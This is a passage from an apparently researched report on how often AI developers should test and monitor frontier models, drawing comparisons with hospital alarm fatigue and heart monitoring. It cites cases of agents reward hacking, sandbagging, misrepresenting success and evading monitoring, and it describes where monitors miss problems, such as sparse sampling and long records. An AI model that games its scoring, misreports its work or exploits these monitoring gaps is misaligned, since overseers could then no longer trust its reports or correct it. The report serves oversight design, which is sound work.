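The comparison is not conclusive. Svennberg also led STROKESTOP, and the two trials measured different outcomes. LOOP's researchers designed it to detect a 35% fall in strokes and clots, so the 20% fall they observed may be real. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* (2026) adds that LOOP was not designed to compare treatment of long and short episodes, so it doesn't prove that doctors can ignore the short ones.

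For an AI developer, the argument for less monitoring holds when a fault's total harm is proportional to how often it occurs, as with slightly worse answers. A weekly sample would find the common faults, and any it missed would be too rare to do much harm. The argument fails for serious misuse, because a single conversation may be enough to do great harm.

### Home monitoring in heart failure

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body, often over several days. Sudden weight gain can therefore be a sign of a coming crisis before the patient needs hospital treatment.

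In Tele-HF, an American trial, one group of patients was asked to phone an automated system every day and answer questions about their weight and symptoms. Their usual clinics reviewed the answers. These patients were about as likely as the others to die or go back into hospital, and many had stopped phoning regularly before the trial ended.

TIM-HF2, a German trial, did find a benefit. Patients' devices sent their weight, blood pressure and heart rhythm every day to a centre staffed day and night by doctors and nurses, who could phone a patient, change the treatment or arrange a hospital admission. These patients lost fewer days to death or unplanned hospital stays for heart trouble, and fewer of them died.

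TIM-HF2 had staff ready to act on a bad reading at any hour, but that can't fully explain its results. An earlier trial by the same German group also had doctors on duty around the clock and found no clear fall in deaths. Its patients were more stable, so there may have been fewer crises to prevent. LOOP also had an organised response, but many of the episodes it found may not have mattered. A staffed response is probably necessary, but monitoring helps only if the signal often points to serious harm that staff can still prevent.

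Daily readings are frequent enough when fluid takes days to build up, so neither heart-failure trial needed second-by-second data. An AI developer can likewise check once a day or once a week for slow changes, such as shifts in who uses a model and for what, even if its software records usage continuously.

### What live monitoring can see in an AI system

A developer that hosts its own model can record how many people use it, what they ask and what it answers. It can also record tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software, such as a command to delete a file. Classifiers can flag possible violations of the developer's rules in these records.

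Rao and colleagues sort monitoring after release into six categories, based on 87 papers and their workshops. They count evaluations as monitoring, so each category includes some things that appear in live records and some that don't. The division in the second and third columns below is this report's own judgement.

| Category | What live records can show | What needs a separate test or study |
|---|---|---|
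| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Errors, repeated requests and complaints | Whether the model does worse on the same tasks than before |
| Operations: is the service consistent? | Slow, failing or misdirected requests | Whether all servers give equally good answers |
| Human factors: is it clear to users and of high quality? | Users' corrections and reactions | Whether users know when to trust an answer |
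| Security: can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Known attacks, forbidden requests and unusual tool calls | Weaknesses and dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet |
| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Answers that break a stated rule | Whether staff follow the company's procedures |
| Large-scale impacts: does it help people flourish? | What people use it for | How it affects their lives afterwards |

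Live monitoring is especially good at finding rare faults in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Users would receive such advice about 100 times a day, so a monitor that caught only one case in five would still catch about 20 a day, and the developer could learn of the fault on the day it began.

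Monitoring can also reveal faults that users don't notice. As OpenAI explains, people often react to a bad answer without realizing it, and a reasoning model can sometimes detect the reaction and work out its cause.

Logs can't reveal an ability that nobody has used yet. If the ability is helping an expert make a biological weapon, the first sign in the logs might also be the first serious misuse, leaving no time to detect the ability and act beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frontier system's abilities depend on context, prompting and the tools connected to it. Logs therefore show what users have obtained from a model so far, whereas a good test is designed to find out what a skilled and determined person could obtain.

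Tests are also better for measuring change in the model itself, because the developer can ask the same questions each time. If the share of flagged conversations doubles in a week, a safeguard may have weakened, or a news story may have led curious people to try forbidden requests. If the model still answers a fixed set of questions as it did before, the increase probably came from a change in what users asked.

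Monitoring also covers only the places where someone has switched it on. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as unsafe, but the models were running in a test environment with some safeguards disabled. Developers can't see what happens when other people run an open-weight model on their own computers, so for these models they have to rely on tests and outside reports.

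### OpenAI's layered system

Checking every action thoroughly would be very expensive, so developers can run a cheap check on everything and a more thorough one on whatever it flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system, which the company uses to monitor its internal use of its models. The aim is to alert people in time to intervene before an incident escalates.

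| Stage | What does the checking |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Activation probes, small programs that read the numbers inside a model as it works |
| Layer 1 | Another AI model, which reviews the activity |
| Layer 2 | An AI agent that investigates |
| Layer 3 | A further automated investigation |
| Response | People |

Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model has to calculate anyway. Layering checks can also save money. Suppose a hypothetical company has a million sessions a day and runs a first check on each one for a tenth of a cent. That check flags 1% of sessions for a second check at 5 cents each, which refers 100 sessions for investigation at $5 each. The total is $2,000 a day, whereas investigating every session would cost $5 million.

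The saving comes with lower sensitivity, because every layer must flag a problem before it reaches a person. If three layers each catch 90% of the real problems that reach them, people will hear of only about 73%. The first layer deserves the most care, since no later layer examines what it misses. A developer can give it a low threshold for flagging and let the later layers remove most of the false alarms.

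OpenAI evaluates its monitoring system in several complementary ways. It runs the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams test the system. Tests on recorded incidents show whether the system would catch a known problem again. If it catches 54 of 60 such cases, its sensitivity to similar problems is probably between 80% and 95%. But these are all problems that somebody has already found, so its sensitivity to new kinds of problem may be much lower.

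Auditing traffic that the monitor did not flag can reveal some of those new kinds. Random audits are good for finding the monitor's common failures but poor for ruling out rare ones. If careful reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 has a problem they would recognise. With a million sessions a day, that could still leave nearly 1,000 missed problems every day.

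OpenAI also considers how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do. Training a model to set off fewer alarms carries the same risk as training it to pass a test it failed. If alerts fall after such training, that is weak evidence of improvement unless separate tests also show the model has improved.

OpenAI uses monitoring alongside other checks. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which auditors search for bad behaviour. It treats each method as having its own blind spots. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds safeguards that block an action. When harm follows within seconds, blocking is the only kind of continuous check that helps, because an alert would reach a person too late.

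### How much monitoring is worth

The yearly-cost formula can include continuous monitoring. Let m be its yearly cost, v the share of problems it can reveal, and r the average time, in years, from the onset of such a problem until someone acts on the alert. Periodic tests then need to find only the remaining share, 1 − v:

yearly cost = m + λdvr + c/T + λ(1 − v)dT/2

In the earlier example, which relied on periodic tests alone, testing every 73 days brought the total cost of testing and undetected harm to $5 million a year. Suppose monitoring reveals 60% of problems and someone acts on them within a day. The best interval between tests rises to 115 days, and the total falls to $3.2 million plus the cost of monitoring. The monitoring is therefore worth up to about $1.8 million a year.

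If the developer gave up periodic tests, the other 40% of problems would continue until somebody found them some other way. If that took a year, those problems would cost $10 million, twice as much as the tests-only schedule. Shortening r would not help, because these problems never set off an alert.

A slow response removes most of the benefit of monitoring. If alerts wait 30 days for someone to act on them, problems that the monitor has already detected cause another $1.2 million of harm a year, and the monitoring is worth only about $0.6 million. Gaps in staffing also add delay, however fast the software is. If a problem sets off an alert at nine on Friday evening and nobody reads it until nine on Monday morning, the detection delay is at least 60 hours.

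### Which method suits which problem

The best method depends on whether a problem produces detectable signs in ordinary use and whether someone can act on them before serious harm occurs. The table applies these two criteria to the problems likely to arise after release, and adds two problems that live monitoring can't reveal.

| Problem | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update or configuration | Both | Complaints and errors appear quickly, but a quick test after each change can catch what averages hide |
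| New tool or agent software | Both | Monitoring shows how people use the tool; a test shows what else it makes possible |
| Better prompting methods | Periodic tests | Each conversation may look ordinary while the system becomes more capable |
| New attack technique | Both | Monitoring may catch its first use; a test shows whether the repair works |
| New kinds of user | Continuous recording, with a weekly or monthly review | The change is slow and rarely needs an immediate response |
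| Flaw that appears in ordinary use | Continuous monitoring | Users produce far more cases than testers can |
| Dangerous ability that nobody has used | Periodic tests, and a test of every new model | It leaves no trace until someone uses it |
| Drift in a model that learns from use | Both | Monitoring can show how behaviour shifts; only fixed tests compare the model with its earlier self |
| Problem in released weights | Tests before release, then outside reports | The developer can't see how people use their copies |
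| Poor decisions or communication within the company | Audits | The evidence is in records and interviews, not in the model's traffic |

Where the table gives both methods, each can improve the other. A problem that monitoring finds in live use can become a new question in the periodic test. When testers find a weakness, the developer can set the monitor to look for it and search old logs to see whether anyone has already exploited it.

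## Set alert thresholds that reviewers can keep up with

Even a very accurate monitor can raise more alerts than people can check. Suppose a developer has 1 million sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it correctly flags 9 sessions and wrongly flags about 1,000, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes 10 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 21 eight-hour shifts a day. To cover weekends as well, the developer would need about 30 full-time reviewers.

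False alarms add up when a developer repeats a test every month, and a continuous monitor in effect repeats its test a million times a day. Let p be the share of sessions that are harmful, s the monitor's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions it flags. Then:

share of alerts that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate f must be about as small as ps. In this example, f would have to fall from 1,000 false alarms per million harmless sessions to nine. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would hardly help, because it would add one real alert a day without removing any false ones.

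A follow-up check can help much more. If it keeps 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 29 alerts a day remain, and about 30% of them are real. One person can check them in five hours. The follow-up check also lowers the share of harmful sessions that reach a person from 90% to 85.5%. OpenAI's layered system works on this principle.

The follow-up check needs evidence the monitor did not use, such as the whole session or the account's history. If the check repeats the monitor's mistakes and keeps half the false alerts, more than 500 a day will remain, enough to fill 11 shifts.

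### Match the threshold to the number of reviewers

Many monitors give each session a suspicion score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. In the invented example below, five reviewers can check 240 alerts a day, which they pick at random.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Share checked | Harmful sessions found per day |
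|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 98% | 1% | 10,010 | 2.4% | 0.2 |
| Low | 90% | 0.1% | 1,009 | 24% | 2.1 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 107 | 100% | 7 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.001% | 14 | 100% | 4 |

The high threshold works best, although the monitor then misses three in ten harmful sessions. At the lower thresholds, reviewers would do better if they started with the highest scores, but they would still leave most alerts unread. Developers should count unread alerts as misses when they report a monitor's sensitivity.

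Reviewers also need some spare time. If alerts arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, queueing theory gives the average time from an alert to the end of its check, for a single reviewer:

average time = average checking time / (1 − share of the reviewer's time that is busy)

With 10-minute checks, this comes to 50 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time and 200 minutes for one who is busy 95% of the time. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. This waiting adds to the detection delay.

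The developer can also hire more reviewers. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, a 10-minute check costs about $17, and finding one real alert costs about $1,900 when 0.9% of alerts are real. That is a low price for catching a serious cyberattack but a high one for catching a rude answer. Checking all 1,009 daily alerts would cost about $6 million a year, compared with about $170,000 for the 29 left after the follow-up check.

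### What constant alarms do to hospital staff

Hospitals have long dealt with monitors that raise too many alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 times a day for each occupied bed, about once every eight minutes.

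Nurses with research training examined 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms, but at least about 80% of the rest were also false. Many of the true alarms needed no treatment. Excluding a patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, were true. Only 12 of these episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines advise treatment. The study measured the burden of alarms on staff but did not test how staff responded to it.

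For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. The researchers then estimated how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no staff were in the room.

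| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the median response time was similar after few alarms (9.8 minutes) and after the most (8.3 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer after the most alarms, compared with about 18 minutes or longer after few. Because an average can hide the longest delays, an AI developer should also track the slowest tenth of responses.

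Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for the nurses' workload, and a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may have had more to do. The study also did not measure whether slow responses harmed any child.

A larger study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect across 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. Confirmation of high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while confirmation of the others slowed by a second for about every five. The two studies do not directly conflict, because confirming an alarm is quicker than going to see the patient. The Swedish results suggest that staff can keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider serious.

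### Reminders that doctors dismiss

Reviewers of AI alerts mostly read text on a screen, so their work is more like a doctor's use of electronic records than like bedside nursing. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners who received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years.

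Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. This suggests that AI developers should track alerts per case and the share of repeats, as well as the total number of alerts.

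Fatigue might also build up simply because people see the same alert for months, though the evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found no general decline in responses to six new reminders, but they cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about joining clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Dismissing an alert can be the right decision. Ancker and colleagues did not check which dismissals were appropriate, and a doctor may dismiss a vaccine reminder because the patient has already had the vaccine. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on a children's ward did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they judged that the child needed nothing. According to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), as few as 1% of alarms on such wards are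 clinically important, so nurses may have to ignore most of them to get other work done.

The evidence that alarm fatigue causes missed emergencies comes mainly from investigations of individual deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose heart stopped in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration and the main American hospital accreditor have also attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. These cases show that alarm fatigue can lead to missed emergencies but not how often it does, because nobody investigates the many false alarms that staff ignore without harm.

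### Software that predicts sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals have used software from the company Epic to predict sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the software on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The software raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

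Only about one in eight patients the software flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already treated many of those in time. Just 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received prompt antibiotics. The one-in-38 figure is the one that matters to a reviewer, because an alert about something people already know saves no time.

The software never flagged these missed cases, so they aren't evidence of alert fatigue. The study shows that a monitor can create a lot of work and still have poor sensitivity, so a developer can't assume that a long queue means the monitor is catching most problems.

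Epic has since released a better model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

The score that achieved this sensitivity ranged from 14 out of 100 at one health system to 37 at another. A threshold that works for one AI product may likewise be far too low or too high for another, so the developer should set each product's threshold using that product's own traffic.

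It should also recheck the threshold when that traffic changes. The University of Michigan turned off alerts from Epic's earlier model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have caused the increase in alerts.

### What reduces alarms, and whether patients benefit

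It helps to find out where the alarms come from. In Drew and colleagues' study, one patient with a lasting irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Much of this came from repeated alarms about that heartbeat and about a heart rate slightly above the standard limit, and the nurse could have changed both settings. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a similar count, made before the unit tried to cut its alarms. Vital-sign monitors produced 75% of the audible alarms, and most of the oxygen-level alarms were low-priority ones that stopped without anyone silencing them.

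A short delay before alerting can prevent alarms that would soon stop on their own. The monitors in San Francisco raised 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart's electrical signal that can mean poor blood supply. Doctors look for a change that lasts at least a minute, so waiting a minute would have removed the 91% of these alarms that ended sooner. An AI monitor can also wait for a second suspicious action before alerting anyone, provided the first can't do serious harm by itself.

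Grouping repeated alerts also reduces the work. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of sepsis alerts were right when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, but only about 4% were when they counted every prediction separately. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate.

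An AI developer could combine all the alerts about one account or task into a single case. This is safer than silencing repeat alerts, because a second alert may concern a different and more serious action.

Hospitals have also tried removing useless alerts and training staff. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists dismissed 93% of alerts before their hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses dealt effectively with 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. Nurses still responded ineffectively to more than half of the alarms, so training may be less useful than removing the alarms.

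None of these results shows that patients fared better. The pharmacist and manual studies measured responses, and Wong and colleagues did not design theirs to measure deaths. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that hospitals have managed to rank medication alerts by severity and suppress some of them, but only in single-site studies. Fewer alarms probably make the work more bearable, but whoever removes them still has to check that no important ones were removed.

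Increasing monitoring can undo its benefits. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched the alarms off.

### How many false alarms AI monitors raise

Much of the evidence on AI monitors concerns reward hacking, in which a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a 2026 study, very probably Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, in which AI models searched agents' logs for reward hacking. The models caught about 98% of cases but raised about three false alarms for every two real cases they found. They also caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging cases, in which a model deliberately does badly, but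 those cases were all artificial.

By this count 40% of the alerts were real, a far higher share than in most hospital studies. But that share depends on how common cheating was. If 2% of the logs contained cheating, the false-alarm rate was about 3%. At that rate, if 10 sessions in a million were harmful, the same AI auditor would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every harmful session it caught.

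Other monitors have similar or higher false-alarm rates. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on about 5,000 examples of honest work and reward hacking, and their false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. Even at 2.2%, a million harmless sessions a day would produce 22,000 false alerts, enough to fill about 460 reviewer shifts.

A developer could set a higher threshold than Quan and colleagues, who used the middle of the scale. That might especially help the worst model, which flagged a lot of honest work because its scores tended to be too high. But a higher threshold would also miss more cheating, and the models already missed more of it in records with many steps and tool use, which most resemble an agent's work. The four strongest models with complete results had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower in those records than elsewhere.

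These rates are weak evidence about misuse filters, which look for things like requests for help with weapons, because such requests may be easier or harder to recognise than cheating. Someone judging a developer's filter should ask for its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, since the rate on a test set full of suspicious requests could be quite different.

Some bad behaviour is fairly common. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of it evading monitoring. At that rate, a million sessions would include about 20,000 cases of each. Even with no false alarms, checking 20,000 cases would take more than 400 shifts. For a problem this common, people should read a sample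 of cases, and the developer should spend the remaining effort fixing the cause.

### Telling cheating from honest failure

An agent that reports more success than it achieved may have cheated or made a mistake. Mistakes are much more common, so a monitor that confuses the two will overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent had to match orders with delivery records and could cheat by dropping difficult orders or marking unfinished ones complete. The table gives results for 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures.

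| Monitor | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that judged actions by their effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Same model with a list of forbidden actions | 13 | 20 |
| More capable model that judged actions by their effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, with no AI model | 14 | 1 |

New instructions made the small model catch more cheating, but only by flagging more honest failures as well. The more capable model was better at telling the two apart, but with so few cases, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

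The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane wrote them for these two ways of cheating. They would not catch a new method, and the more capable model didn't either. In another 30 cases, the agent tried to raise its completion percentage by doing extra orders that nobody had asked for. The model usually described this correctly but never flagged it.

When Kezendirane repeated the test with 25 of these cases, the small model flagged all of them and none of the honest ones that looked similar. But its explanations described things that had not happened. A reviewer who checked them against the log might have dismissed a correct alert because its stated reason was false.

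Developers can therefore use fixed rules for known problems and keep AI models for the rest. They can also use a check that takes little compute to decide which records need a full audit. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this approach in two simulated multi-agent systems. The approach detected the same harmful actions as auditing every record in full, while processing 82% and 86% less text.

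In the same paper, a rule that flagged records by adding up small signs of suspicion contributed eight correct detections and one false alarm on one set of records, but two correct detections and five false alarms on another. A developer should therefore test a rule on records that were not used to design it.

### How Anthropic handles its alerts

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 that describes how it monitors its staff's use of AI. AI models read samples of the traffic afterwards, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the report.

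| Internal traffic | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A further automated stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. If each case takes an hour, that is a little more than one person's full-time work. The blog post gives no false-alarm rate for either stage, so it doesn't show how many real problems the filtering removes.

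Fifty cases a week is manageable partly because the monitors check only a small share of some kinds of traffic. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the company samples individual exchanges at random, an incident confined to one exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. If an incident spans 500 exchanges, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is sampled, though that exchange may look harmless by itself.

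Anthropic later announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on frontier models. Wider coverage means more work for reviewers, because reading all of a stream instead of 0.2% of it multiplies the alerts by 500 unless the monitor becomes more accurate.

A short queue can also mean that something has broken. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so no alerts reached reviewers. When Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept, it found no worrying misuse. A developer can catch this kind of failure by sending a harmless test case through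 every monitor each day and raising an alarm if no alert arrives.

### Whether AI reviewers remove fatigue

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. AI may also review at least as well as people do. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested whether reviewers could identify 33 ways in which someone had sabotaged research. People with AI assistance scored 21.9%, counting partial answers as half. Three leading models scored 31.8% to 37.1%, although the difference could be due to chance. Both the people and the models missed most of the sabotage, so replacing the people with AI would have reduced the workload without making the review reliable.

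AI reviewers also have a weakness that resembles fatigue. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger (2026) in which frontier models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. A developer can split long records into shorter pieces, but this makes some problems harder to see. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues point out that a judge that reads one record at a time misses failures visible only across several. Anthropic has caught some attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests.

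AI reviewers' mistakes may also be more alike than people's. A tired nurse may miss one alarm and respond to the next, whereas Kezendirane's more capable model missed the unfamiliar kind of cheating all 30 times. Adding more copies of the same model would not have helped, but a different model, a fixed rule or a person might have caught the cheating.

People then have to check the AI reviewers' work. METR used AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face breach because the evidence included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. Hall and Thompson report that this cost about $400,000 in computing, and that the investigators were still unsure whether the AI's reports were truthful.

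AI reviewers therefore do most of the tedious reading, but some errors end up among the alerts they discard, which people are less likely to check. In the example at the start of this section, the follow-up check discards about 980 alerts a day, including roughly one real alert every two days. A person who reads 50 randomly chosen discarded alerts a day will find a real one only about every six weeks.

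The developer can get a quicker answer by planting known harmful sessions among the ordinary ones. If it plants 100 and 85 reach a reviewer, the automated stages miss roughly 15% of such sessions. The developer can also count how many of those 85 the reviewers dismiss. If they dismiss a larger share in busy weeks than in quiet ones, fatigue is a likely cause, and the developer should raise the threshold, improve the follow-up check or hire more reviewers.

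## Compare the schedules that developers and laws have set

Most rules that developers and lawmakers have written for frontier models concern publishing or updating documents. Few set a date for retesting a model. The table compares three developers' policies with laws in the EU, California and New York.

The first row describes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's row describes its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's describes its Frontier Safety Framework as of 2025. The EU's AI Act places general duties on developers of the most capable models, and the European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

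| Rule | Regular interval | Other triggers | Duty to test again | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model that poses significantly more risk | No fixed date for an unchanged model | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | None | New frontier models; changes that make an earlier assessment out of date | Yes, after a trigger | Voluntary |
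| Google DeepMind | No number given | Progress fast enough to use up the safety margin | Yes, "regularly" | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | None for general-purpose models | None listed | Yes, but with no date | Law; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report every 6 months on the most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes, serious incidents, and evidence that old tests no longer hold | Yes, as part of a full risk assessment | Optional, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
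| SB 53 | Yearly review of the developer's framework; summaries of internal risk assessments every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | New or substantially modified model | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Law; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Yearly review of the developer's framework | New or substantially modified model | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Law from 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

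### Testing again and reporting again

A developer can meet several of these duties without running any tests. SB 53 requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to review their safety framework every year, but a developer could do that by rereading it and changing nothing. The law also requires them to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so a developer that has made no new assessment has nothing new to summarise.

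Anthropic's policy is similar in this respect. A Risk Report must give the evaluation results for every model it covers, and Anthropic promises to put significant effort into looking for evidence of risk. But the policy doesn't require the results to be new. For a model that hasn't changed, an autumn report could repeat test results from the spring.

The EU Code comes closest to a regular duty to test. A developer that signs it must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, and each update requires a full risk assessment, including an evaluation of the model. The developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed. A developer might use the first exception for a model it has not changed even though users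 have found better prompts, but the Code separately requires an update whenever the developer has reason to think its earlier safety argument no longer holds. Between full assessments, the developer must also run lighter tests at trigger points it defines itself, for example by time or computing power.

Anyone who judges a schedule should ask for the date of each test as well as the date of the report, because a recent report may use results that are months old.

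### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company extended this to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how the longer interval worked. Anthropic would fully test a model, new or existing, once it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a full test. Either of two conditions was enough:

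- The model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as raw computing power, so a fourfold rise means the model performs as if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computing power.
- Six months' worth of further training, better prompts and better agent software had accumulated. Anthropic counted this in calendar time because it had no way to measure such improvements directly.

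Ideally, Anthropic would finish the full test within about a month. Once it had approved the stronger safeguards a dangerous model needed, it would also review and re-approve them at least once a year.

The fourfold condition made the schedule speed up whenever progress did, whereas someone has to shorten a calendar interval. In Version 3.4's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months and the six-month condition would be met first. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and a fourfold rise would take 3.8 months.

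In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced both conditions with Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, along with internal models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. It describes safeguards as well as abilities, and must account for decisions made since the last report to use risky models internally.

Anthropic also analyses risks between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when an internal model is found to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, and Anthropic then has 30 days to publish. These rules should catch large jumps. They are less likely to catch an old model becoming more useful to attackers as prompts and tools improve, which the six-month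 condition in version 2.2 explicitly covered.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and allowed each report to describe the company as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It was the fifth version in less than five months, so an outsider checking whether Anthropic kept a promise must first find out which version applied at the time. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not assess whether those procedures kept the risk low. The policy's roadmap of planned safety improvements is even looser because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, Anthropic says the goals in it are not hard commitments.

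### What other developers promise

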